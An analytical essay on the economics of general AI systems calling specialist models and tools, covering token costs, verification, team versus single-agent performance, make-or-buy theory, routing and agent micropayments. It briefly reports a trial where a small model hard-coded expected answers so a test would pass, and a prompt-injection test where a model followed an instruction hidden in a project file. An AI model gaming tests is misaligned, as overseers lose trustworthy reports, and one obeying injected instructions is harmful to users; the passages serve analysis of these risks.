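Results can also bypass the model. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives the example of copying the transcript of a two-hour meeting from one service to another. With ordinary calls, the transcript passes through the model twice, which can add 50,000 tokens. If the model instead writes a short program to move the transcript, it never has to read it. This cuts token use in the example from 150,000 to 2,000. A similar feature produced a more typical saving in Anthropic's tests on complex research tasks, reducing average use by 37%, from 43,588 tokens to 27,297. Running model-written programs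 requires a secure environment and monitoring, which also cost money. But the agent can save a working program and reuse it, so it doesn't have to work out how to brief the same specialist each time.

Better descriptions reduce mistakes too. In Anthropic's tests, adding sample requests raised accuracy on complicated inputs from 72% to 90%. *AT-AT* (2026) rewrites descriptions automatically, based on records of agents using the tools. On three sets of tools already in use, the new descriptions cut the number of calls by 24% to 33%. The tests were small, though, and the quality of the work fell slightly on two of the three sets.

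The caller also needs to estimate what the task would cost if it did the work itself, and models are bad at this. When Bai and colleagues had models predict their own token use, the correlation with actual use was at most 0.39 (a perfect prediction would score 1), and every model tended to underestimate. A system that underestimates its own costs will call specialists less often than it should. Making the estimate also adds a cost, which was 32% of the cost of doing the task for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and less than 6% for GPT-5.2.

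### Work that doesn't divide

Some tasks are hard to share even when messages take little time or money to send. Ngo gave the example of writing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, which depended on an overall impression that kept changing. A service that wrote one section would need the whole impression, updated after each change. Briefing it might take longer than writing the section. Ngo added that combining separate modules to do a new task is also difficult, and probably requires a broad understanding of the world.

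Drexler, by contrast, expects real tasks to fall into loosely coupled clusters, with little information passing between them. Each description is right about some work, depending on how much information has to pass between the parts and how often it changes. Someone writing an essay can easily ask an outside service to check a date or draw a chart, but can't easily hand over the argument.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six kinds of work, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and giving both arrangements similar overall budgets. Teams did best on financial research, where one agent could read the news while another searched company filings and a third studied operations. Teams with a coordinator averaged 63% on this work, compared with 35% for a single agent, a relative improvement of 81%.

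Teams did worst at crafting objects in the video game *Minecraft*, where each step depends on the last. Single agents scored 57%, while the four kinds of team scored between 17% and 35%. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stones in place and finished the job. A team split the task among three agents, though only the work of the one that did the crafting was necessary. The other two researched the recipe and checked the inventory, which every agent could already see.

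Across all six kinds of work, the average effect of using a team was close to zero. Teams also needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance, so a task that costs 20 cents with a single agent would cost between 32 cents and $1.24 with a team.

Kim and colleagues also concluded that extra agents tend to worsen results once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is less certain than the effect of divisibility. Single agents scored below it on computer administration tasks too, yet teams there ranged from 2% better to 19% worse. A low score leaves a team room to improve, but it doesn't make the work divisible. If the threshold holds, teams will be useful for fewer jobs as general models improve. Claude Fable 5.2 recently scored 69% on Vals AI's test of similar financial research, above the best teams' average in this study.

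The members of these teams were general models, so the results measure the cost of dividing work, not the value of specialised skill. A chess engine doesn't need to coordinate with teammates, and it uses almost none of the caller's budget. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* suggests that much of the cost of dividing work is avoidable when the members differ only in their instructions. A single agent that loads the right instructions as needed can come close to a team's performance with far fewer tokens.

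### Judging an answer you couldn't have produced

Callers often use specialists for expertise they lack, so they may be unable to tell whether an answer is right. But checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, while checking the answer only requires multiplying 89 by 97. A general system can run tests on a program or send a proof to an exact checker without being able to write either one. It can't judge tomorrow's weather forecast today, but it can compare a hundred past forecasts with what happened. A bad legal opinion, though, may go unnoticed until a dispute arises years later.

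A check is worth paying for if it costs less than the chance of an error times the chance of catching it times the damage it would do. Suppose a specialist is wrong 1% of the time and each error costs $100. A check that catches 80% of errors is worth up to 80 cents per answer. If the caller knows so little about the subject that it catches only 10%, the check is worth at most 10 cents. When checks are cheap and reliable, the caller can safely use even an unfamiliar specialist. Otherwise, the caller has to rely on the specialist's record or use a specialist only when errors do little harm.

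Another option is to ask two specialists and compare their answers. At 0.2 cents each, two answers cost 0.4 cents. If each specialist is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on about 2% of tasks. Having the general system settle those cases at 20 cents each adds an average of 0.4 cents per task. Both specialists will be wrong on only one task in 10,000. This is much cheaper than having the general system redo every task, but the method depends on the errors being unrelated, which they may not be if both specialists come from the same general model.

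Unnoticed errors accumulate. If a job uses 50 answers, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong without warning, about 40% of such jobs will contain at least one error. Current models may not catch many of these errors. Soni's tools were designed to return values that differed from what a model was likely to remember, and most of the models ignored the returned value on no more than about 5% of the questions. Accepting the values was correct in that test because the tools were always right, but a model that accepts surprising values so readily may also accept wrong ones.

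In Kim and colleagues' experiments, coordination failures caused much more unnecessary work in teams whose members worked separately, with nobody checking the results, than in teams with a coordinator. The effect on final results was smaller, with teams failing 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents, depending on the arrangement.

Checking can also cost enough to cancel the savings. Mane calls this the "verification tax". If an expensive model has to read everything that a cheap one read, the owner still pays for those tokens. Mane's solution is to have the expensive model read only the finished change and the original specification. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a study of a software team made up of AI agents, in which code review used 59.4% of all tokens. Only the extra checking that a call requires counts as a handling cost, because a system that does a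 task itself also has to check its work. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, spent about 17% of its steps on testing and verification when it worked alone in Bai and colleagues' study.

The system that did the work shouldn't be the only one to check it. Mane gave a small model a programming task that could only honestly end in a failed test. In 10 of 13 set-ups, the model wrote the expected answer into the program so that the test would pass. This was an informal trial with one family of models, but it shows how an automatic check can hide an error when the system being checked has access to the expected answer.

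### The risk of using outside tools

Everything a tool returns enters the caller's context window, and a language model can mistake this information for instructions. An outsider who controls the returned text could try to make the caller reveal private information or take another harmful action. Mane tested this by hiding a harmless instruction in an ordinary project file, and a small model followed it in 16 of 20 trials. A larger model might follow such instructions less often, but a caller that makes millions of calls needs a very low failure rate.

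The risk from hidden instructions in a specialist's output depends on what the specialist can return and what the caller can do. A legal chess move has almost no room for a hidden instruction, while a web page has plenty. The caller can reduce the risk by accepting only answers in a fixed format, or by keeping the part of the system that reads outside text away from private data and payments. Each precaution makes the specialist more expensive to use.

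Sending data to a specialist is also risky. Anthropic describes a way to copy customers' contact details between two services while the model sees only placeholders. That hides the details from the model, but a specialist that needs them to do its job would still see them.

### Whether more capable systems handle specialists more cheaply

A more capable general system may be better at using specialists, but it is also better at doing the work itself. Whether calling a specialist remains worthwhile depends on how fast running costs fall compared with the cost of handling the call. Suppose the general system does a task for 20 cents, a specialist charges 0.2 cents, and choosing, briefing and checking the specialist costs 5 cents. If both systems' running costs fall tenfold with each generation and the handling cost falls fourfold, then after two generations a call saves about 0.2 cents but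 costs 0.3 cents to handle, so it is no longer worthwhile. If running costs instead fall fourfold and the handling cost tenfold, a call after two generations saves about 1.2 cents and costs 0.05 cents to handle, a larger saving relative to the handling cost than today.

Briefing costs seem to be falling faster than running costs. Loading tool descriptions only on demand removed most of their cost in a single step, and any fall in token prices would reduce it further. Some of these methods also require a more capable model, since writing code that moves data between tools takes good programming ability.

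Progress in choosing is less consistent. In Anthropic's tests, the newer Opus 4.5 without the search feature did better than the older Opus 4 with it. But in Wu and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 and a much weaker open model both scored 0.09 below what perfect choices would have achieved. A more capable model doesn't automatically learn when to ask for help, especially if its training rewards only correct answers.

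Greater ability will probably make checking easier, but that doesn't always favour specialists. A system that learns enough law to judge a legal opinion has also learned much of what it needs to write one, so by the time it can easily supervise a legal specialist, it may no longer need it. But a caller can reliably check a proof or a program without having the skill to produce it, and the same is true of a simulation it can compare with measurements. It can use a specialist for these tasks long before it could match one, and keep using it while the specialist costs less or does better work.

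## Who owns the specialists and who pays for the call

The price of calling an outside specialist may have little to do with the cost of running it. A developer that owns the specialist pays only for the computing, say 0.2 cents for a task, but an outside owner wants a profit and will charge what buyers are willing to pay.

### The most an owner can charge

The owner of a specialised system can't charge more than the buyer's cheapest alternative costs. Even if no competitor sells the same service, the buyer can do the task itself or build a substitute. Suppose a general system can do a task for $0.20, and an equally good substitute would cost $15,000 to build and $0.002 per task to run. Over 100,000 tasks, building adds $0.15 to each task, so the substitute costs $0.152 per task in total. If the owner charges more than that, the buyer saves money by building.

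The limit depends on the buyer's volume. For 10,000 tasks, a substitute would cost about $1.50 per task, so the limit is the 20 cents it costs the general system to do the task itself. For a million tasks, the substitute brings the limit down to 1.7 cents. Handling costs of 5 cents a call reduce the small buyer's limit to 15 cents. They affect the large buyer's limit less, because a substitute needs briefing and checking too.

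A buyer may pay much more for a better specialist. If the specialist is four percentage points more accurate than anything the buyer could build, and each success is worth $100, the buyer will pay up to $4.15 per call.

An owner will usually accept any price above the running cost, because the money for building the specialist is already spent. Competition between equally good specialists pushes the price towards that level. A sole supplier can charge much more, which prevents some useful calls. Suppose each call costs 0.2 cents to run and 5 cents to handle, and the supplier charges everyone 10 cents. A general system that can do the task for 12 cents will do it itself, because calling the specialist would cost it 15 cents. The call would have used only 5.2 cents' worth of resources, so 6.8 cents are wasted. The owner could avoid this by charging a flat fee for access plus 0.2 cents per call.

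The limit falls when substitutes become cheaper to build, even if nobody builds one. If coding agents could make the same substitute for $1,000, the limit at 100,000 tasks would fall from 15.2 cents to 1.2 cents, and the owner would have to cut its price to keep the customer. A general system that is good at building specialists might therefore keep calling outside ones but pay little more than their running costs.

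### Why companies make some things and buy others

Economists have a theory of when companies make what they need and when they buy it. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase asked why companies exist if markets can coordinate production through prices. He answered that using a market has costs, because buyers have to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. A company avoids some of these costs by organising the work internally, but management has costs too. The company grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as making it on the market.

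If it takes $500 of staff time to find a supplier and agree terms, that adds 50 cents to each of 1,000 calls, which is more than the total cost of having the general system do the task. Spread over 100,000 calls, it adds half a cent to each. Coase also noted that most inventions change both the cost of organising work and the cost of using the market, so an invention can make companies larger or smaller. AI changes both costs, because coding agents make it cheaper to build and shared connection standards make it cheaper to buy from outside. The patchwork AGI hypothesis relies on this second change, a fall in transaction costs.

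Oliver Williamson added the risk of depending on one supplier. In *Transaction-Cost Economics* (1979), he argued that the best arrangement depends on how often the parties deal with each other, how uncertain the future is, and how much they must invest in things useful only in that relationship. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) describes how a buyer may start with many possible suppliers but can't easily leave one after making such an investment.

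Suppose a developer can choose between five equally good specialists that charge 1 cent per call, and spends $10,000 adapting its system to one of them. Over the next 100,000 calls, that specialist's supplier can raise its price by nearly 10 cents per call before the developer would save money by spending another $10,000 to switch. The supplier faces the opposite risk if it spends $15,000 on a specialist that only one customer can use, because the customer can then demand a price just above the running cost. Long contracts and mergers reduce both risks.

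The developer of a general system should therefore rent a specialist when it needs one only occasionally, or when switching is easy. Replacing Stockfish with another chess engine, for example, would require little work. For frequent tasks, the developer should build its own version if it can. Buying the specialist's owner makes most sense when the developer needs the specialist constantly and can't copy it.

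OpenAI builds some specialised tools itself and uses other companies' services for others, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. In September and October 2026, it added its own meeting note-taker and slide editor to ChatGPT, although other companies sell software for both jobs. But it uses two outside companies, Plaid to connect users' bank accounts and Linq to send text messages for its personal agents. The products it built consist mostly of software and a general model, whereas a bank connection or a messaging service also needs access to other companies' systems. Using a supplier also took some work, since OpenAI had outside firms and its own models test Linq's security.

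### What makes a specialist hard to replace

A specialist's owner has more bargaining power if the buyer can't replicate what the specialist provides, such as exclusive data. Since September 2026, some American users have been able to see their Experian credit report and score in ChatGPT, updated monthly. A general model could learn how credit scoring works, but it can't work out from general knowledge whether a particular person missed a payment last month. Experian's bargaining power is limited, though, because other credit bureaus hold similar records.

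Data that only helped to train a model gives weaker protection. As *From Model Design to Organizational Design* notes, Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT largely on its own archive of news, filings and prices, but that didn't keep the model ahead of GPT-4. The skill was available from other sources. But a buyer who needs today's bond prices has to get them from someone who has them.

Licences and liability can also protect an owner. When OpenAI introduced its personal finance feature in May 2026, it said that ChatGPT couldn't place trades, file taxes or act as a financial, legal or tax adviser. A general model may know enough to do some of this work, but a customer may need a licensed firm that takes responsibility for mistakes. This protects the firm but not its software, since a tax adviser could replace all its specialised programs with a general model and keep its licence. Replacing software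 in a regulated business takes more than an equally good model, though. Morgan Stanley's tool for summarising client meetings, for example, depends on regulated data systems, procedures for managing the model's risks and a group that oversees it.

Physical equipment is harder still to copy. ChatGPT can find and book restaurant tables, but it needs the restaurants. A booking service has less bargaining power than the restaurants, because OpenTable, Resy and Yelp all offer reservations through ChatGPT in the United States. Similarly, a laboratory would have more bargaining power than a website that sells time in it.

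Finally, an owner can use contract terms to stop buyers from copying a specialist or to limit how they use it. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) note in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* that even models with downloadable weights, such as Llama and Mistral Large, may come with restrictions on commercial use. Terms that forbid training on a specialist's answers matter most here, because distillation needs surprisingly few answers. The labels that trained the head-scan reader cost less than $5. An owner who sells a specialist's answers is also selling training data for its replacement, and may find it hard to prove that a customer has trained on them.

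### A bargaining model with a generalist and a specialist

Qiu and colleagues use game theory to study how a general model's developer might share costs and revenue with a specialist, a company that fine-tunes the model for one field. The game shows how the two companies' incentives can conflict, though it doesn't cover a general system calling a tool.

The companies first agree on how to divide the revenue. The developer then chooses how open to make its model, from almost closed (near 0) to fully open (1). Last, the specialist decides how much to improve the model. Their joint revenue equals the model's final performance. Greater openness makes fine-tuning cheaper but shifts more of the cost of running the model from the developer to the specialist. The developer has to pay to document and release the model, and it gives up sales revenue in return for a smaller gain in reputation.

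The specialist's best choice is

final performance = initial performance + ω × (1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω) ÷ 2

Here ω is openness, c is the running cost per unit of performance, and δ is the developer's agreed share of revenue, which shrinks as the model becomes more open. Suppose the initial performance is 1, δ is 0.5 and c is 0.1. The specialist raises performance to only 1.027 if openness is 0.1, but to 1.45 if the model is fully open.

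The developer may still prefer the smaller improvement. If the reputation gained from a fully open model is worth 10% of revenue, the developer makes a profit of 0.28 at an openness of 0.1 and a loss of about 0.86 at full openness. Qiu and colleagues find that developers with stronger models generally prefer to keep them closed, because they can earn enough without a specialist's improvements. A developer with a weak model has more reason to open it partly and let specialists make it useful. If this is right, progress in general models reduces the opportunities for companies that build on them.

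The game's division of revenue is less convincing. In one of the paper's examples, the developer keeps a strong model almost closed and the specialist adds practically nothing, yet they earn nearly equal amounts (0.492 and 0.491). This happens because the developer can't sell the model alone in the game, so the specialist can demand half the revenue just for taking part. A real developer that could sell its model alone would offer far less.

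The model also has only one company of each kind, and Qiu and colleagues assumed the cost formulas instead of estimating them from data. They mainly studied regulation, and found that penalising closed AI models can shift income towards specialists, but that a developer may withdraw its model if the penalty and the standard of openness are both too high.

### Who pays for the answer

Whoever decides which system handles a request may not be the one who pays for it. Suppose again that a general system charges 20 cents to do a task itself and 5 cents to handle a call to a specialist, and that these cost its developer 8 cents and 2 cents. One specialist is as accurate as the general system and charges 0.2 cents. Another charges $3 but is four percentage points more accurate, on a task where success is worth $100.

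| Who decides | Cheap specialist | More accurate specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Developer paid by the token | Does the task itself | Does the task itself |
| Developer paid by subscription | Calls the specialist | Does the task itself |
| Customer paying the full bill | Calls the specialist | Calls the specialist |

A developer paid by the token makes 12 cents by doing the task itself and only 3 cents by calling either specialist, even if the customer pays the specialist's fee. A developer with a fixed subscription income wants to spend as little as possible. Calling the cheap specialist cuts its cost from 8 cents to 2.2 cents, but calling the accurate one would raise it to $3.02. The customer gains 14.8 cents from a call to the cheap specialist and $1.15 from a call to the accurate one.

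Competition reduces these conflicts, since customers can leave a developer that wastes their money or gives them poor answers. Anthropic charges customers by the token, yet it built the search feature that greatly reduces the tokens they use on tool descriptions. But customers can only react to what they notice, and a large bill or a long wait is easier to notice than a slightly less accurate answer.

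OpenAI's GPT-5 router shows how hard these interests are to balance, although it chose only between general models. OpenAI trained it on signals such as when users switched models, which answers they preferred and whether the answers were correct. Users complained within days of its launch in August 2025. OpenAI said it had fixed faulty routing, raised usage limits and brought back an older model, GPT-4o, for some paying customers (Fortune, 2025).

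In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for people on its free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan, so they would get the fast model unless they asked for reasoning. OpenAI said this was to maximise choice. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% but reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because users preferred quick answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* also stressed users' preference for speed, while Gizmodo described the change as a way to cut costs.

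Both explanations are plausible, and they don't conflict. If a reasoning answer costs ten times as much as a fast one, raising its share from 1% to 7% increases the average cost per answer by about half. A company has little reason to pay that much more for a feature that drives users away. The figures also count against the suspicion that the router existed to push people towards cheaper models, because it sent free users to the expensive model more often. It may still have saved money on subscribers who would otherwise have chosen the expensive model every time.

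In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time its reasoning model spent on paying customers' questions at two settings because users preferred faster responses, according to its *Model Release Notes*. In March, it made automatic switching optional, and business customers could have their requests routed to a smaller model by default. In September, it retired the switching for Plus and Pro subscribers too, except for safety purposes. Since October, the model has depended largely on the customer's plan. Plus subscribers get GPT-6 Sol in ordinary chats, while free and Go users get GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI now controls its costs mainly through plans and usage limits, and users decide which questions need more thought.

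OpenAI has also begun to separate payment for a specialised product from payment for the general model inside it. In a limited preview that started in September 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers can let other companies' apps use their ChatGPT allowance, up to a limit they set for each app. The app's owner can still charge for its own service but no longer pays for that use of the model. This gives the owner less reason to replace the general model with a cheap specialist, since the owner wouldn't keep the savings.

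### Paying for a single call

A general system that uses hundreds of outside specialists needs a cheap way to pay them. Bank cards don't work for very small payments because the fees are too high. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives the payment company Stripe's standard American rate as 2.9% plus 30 cents, so a one-cent call would cost about 30 cents in fees. A monthly account avoids this by combining many calls into one bill, but someone has to open an account with every supplier.

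Several new standards let software pay without an account. The most widely used is x402, named after the web status code 402, "Payment Required". As Hodge (2026) explains in *Who's Actually Paying?*, the software requests something from a server, which replies with a price. The software then repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay, usually in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. A company called a facilitator checks the authorisation, records the payment on a blockchain and pays the network's fee.

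The prices are low enough for agents to buy single calls. In *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, the investment firm a16z crypto gives the example of Firecrawl, which charges a cent per query to collect data from web pages. Another service combines business and contact data from several companies and charges sales teams' agents a few cents per request. A general system might want outside services like these, though they mostly sell access to information.

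*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the network fees for 136.7 million x402 payments came to about $355,583, or 0.26 cents each. A fee of that size adds about a quarter to the cost of a one-cent query. It would more than double the price of a specialist that charges 0.2 cents, but the total would still be under half a cent, compared with 20 cents for the general system in the example. Facilitators currently pay these fees, and some sellers accept one payment for a batch of calls. In a batch of 100, the fee would be about 0.003 cents per call. The cost of checking the answer is therefore likely to matter much more than the payment fee.

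The number of payments greatly overstates real use. Ling and colleagues counted payments worth $44.1 million on Base, one of the main blockchains for x402, in the 280 days to 23 June 2026. But 21% of the payments were fictitious, mostly wallets paying themselves, and another 64% moved money within groups of linked wallets, though some of these could be real purchases that a company handled for its customers. Genuine trade was worth at most $20.3 million, and the researchers could show that only $187,861 went from apparently independent buyers to services they could identify.

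Visa, which has a commercial interest in the subject, published higher figures from research with the analytics firm Artemis. After removing test payments and some artificial ones, they counted 109.6 million x402 payments worth $15.0 million up to April 2026. A newer standard from Stripe and the payments company Tempo had carried 115,000 payments worth about $25,000 in its first few weeks. These totals give average payments of about 14 and 22 cents, although Visa describes the average on both as a fraction of a cent.

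Hodge, who works for the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, estimated how much of the trade involved AI agents. Out of $52.7 million on three blockchains since May 2025, $25.6 million looked like real commerce, and between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like the work of agents. Both estimates count only buyers whose payments varied in size, on the assumption that an agent tries different services while a simple script repeats the same purchase. A general system that had found a good specialist and called it thousands of times at a fixed price would look like a script, so the estimates could leave out the calls that matter here.

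A buyer looking for specialists in the main x402 catalogue will also find many offers that no longer work. Ling and colleagues found that its 25,163 offers on Base led to only 811 payment recipients, of whom 249 had ever earned as much as $10. Just over half of the servers still responded with a request for payment. It is also unclear who is responsible when a purchase goes wrong. Visa notes that it could be the user, the company running the agent, the model's developer or the seller, and that existing dispute rules assume a human buyer and a single identifiable order.
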